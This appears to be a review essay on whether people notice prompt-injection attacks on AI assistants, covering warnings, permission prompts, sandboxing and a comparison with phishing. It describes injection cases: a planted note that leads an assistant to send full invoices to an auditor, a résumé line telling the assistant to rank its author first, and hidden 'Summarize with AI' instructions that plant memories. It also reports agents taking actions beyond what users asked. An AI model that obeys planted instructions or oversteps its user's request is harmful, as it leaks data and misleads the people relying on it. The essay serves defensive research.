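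The researchers found little sign that interruptions annoyed people. Participants rated the experience 4.12 out of 5 for pleasantness with the notice and 4.59 with the alert, but these ratings came from people who missed the attacks anyway. The researchers also cite participants' willingness to recommend the system, although the questionnaire asked whether they would recommend the experiment as a way to raise awareness of AI safety.

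In the experiment, the alert appeared when the output was already suspicious, and people still reported nothing unusual in three quarters of tasks. A real assistant would also need software to detect the attack before it could show an alert. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested such software on pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in the malicious version falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. One detector ranked the malicious email as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

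A warning may protect people even if they never notice the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards particular brands. Participants followed 71.7% of its steering without warnings and 53.7% when a separate program warned them as the steering happened, although 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. Requiring a written response to each warning did not clearly help. If the same holds for corrupted assistants, Li and colleagues' warnings may have helped more than the low rates of perception they found suggest.

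### Asking permission

As a safeguard, many assistants ask the user to approve an action before they take it, but the request may leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the assistant to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user approves because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

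Eighty volunteers each had to approve or reject 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Typical time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
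| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

More information clearly helped, but the volunteers took about twice as long and had a heavier workload. It is uncertain whether the summary worked better than the plain log, because the data are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers also knew that their job was to review actions, and half of the actions were bad, so someone who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably do worse.

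The summary depends on a monitoring program that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, it caught 89% of violations. When the researchers let the program block actions on its own, unsafe outcomes fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. A program that reliable makes the human reviewer less important, at least for violations of clearly stated rules.

People might avoid constant permission requests by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with approving each action. In the study, 113 non-programmers supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, with no attacker involved. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than approving each action did. Most people had chosen "ask me" as their rule, then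 said yes when asked. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

Outside experiments, people also get tired of being asked to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, which spares people hundreds of requests in a session. A better way to reduce requests is to confine the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, where it can do little harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut requests from its coding agent by 84%. It works only if the boundary is set up correctly.

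### Whether this differs in kind from phishing

Li and colleagues argue that agent-mediated deception is fundamentally different from phishing. People inspect an unexpected email for danger, they say, but someone who has given an assistant a job only wants to know whether it has finished. They add that a phisher lies to the victim directly, whereas an agent's lie comes from a helper the victim already trusts.

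The first contrast exaggerates how suspicious people are of email. More than half of the volunteers in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment clicked on the better phishing messages. Delegation also predates AI assistants. Anyone who lets a computer install its own updates delegates a job that hardly any user could inspect. As *CyberDual* (2026) recounts, in 2024 an attacker slipped a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux systems. People who installed those versions were trusting a chain of developers that the attacker had compromised at one point.

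Hijacked email accounts weaken the second contrast, because they let a criminal reach victims through a channel they have good reason to trust. The criminal writes from a colleague's real address, perhaps in the middle of an existing conversation. But the criminal still has to persuade the victim to act, and the victim can phone the colleague first, whereas an assistant with access to the inbox may have sent the data before its user sees anything.

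A human helper can combine both features. A recruiter fooled by a forged reference will sincerely recommend the wrong candidate to a manager who relies on her. But if she found a line in a résumé telling her to rank its author first, she would not obey it, and would probably reject the résumé. An AI assistant may follow the line and then give the manager a fluent explanation of its choice. This failure to separate information from instructions is the newest part of the attack, and the weakness lies in the assistant rather than its user.

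Turning an assistant against its users can also take less effort than planting a backdoor in software. The xz backdoor took a person more than two years to put in place. Over just 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, all by real businesses rather than criminals. The 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so a reader who clicked one might later get advice that favoured the company. Free tools made this about as easy as installing a plug-in. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to manipulating search results, which also corrupted a tool that people relied on. It did not measure whether anyone's advice had changed, and some of the techniques had already stopped working on its own assistant.

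The experiment by Li and colleagues does not show whether people are easier to deceive through an assistant, because no participant received the same lie from another source. Researchers could test this directly by giving some managers a false hiring recommendation from their own assistant and others the same recommendation in an email from a colleague or a stranger. They would then count how many managers in each group hired the wrong candidate.
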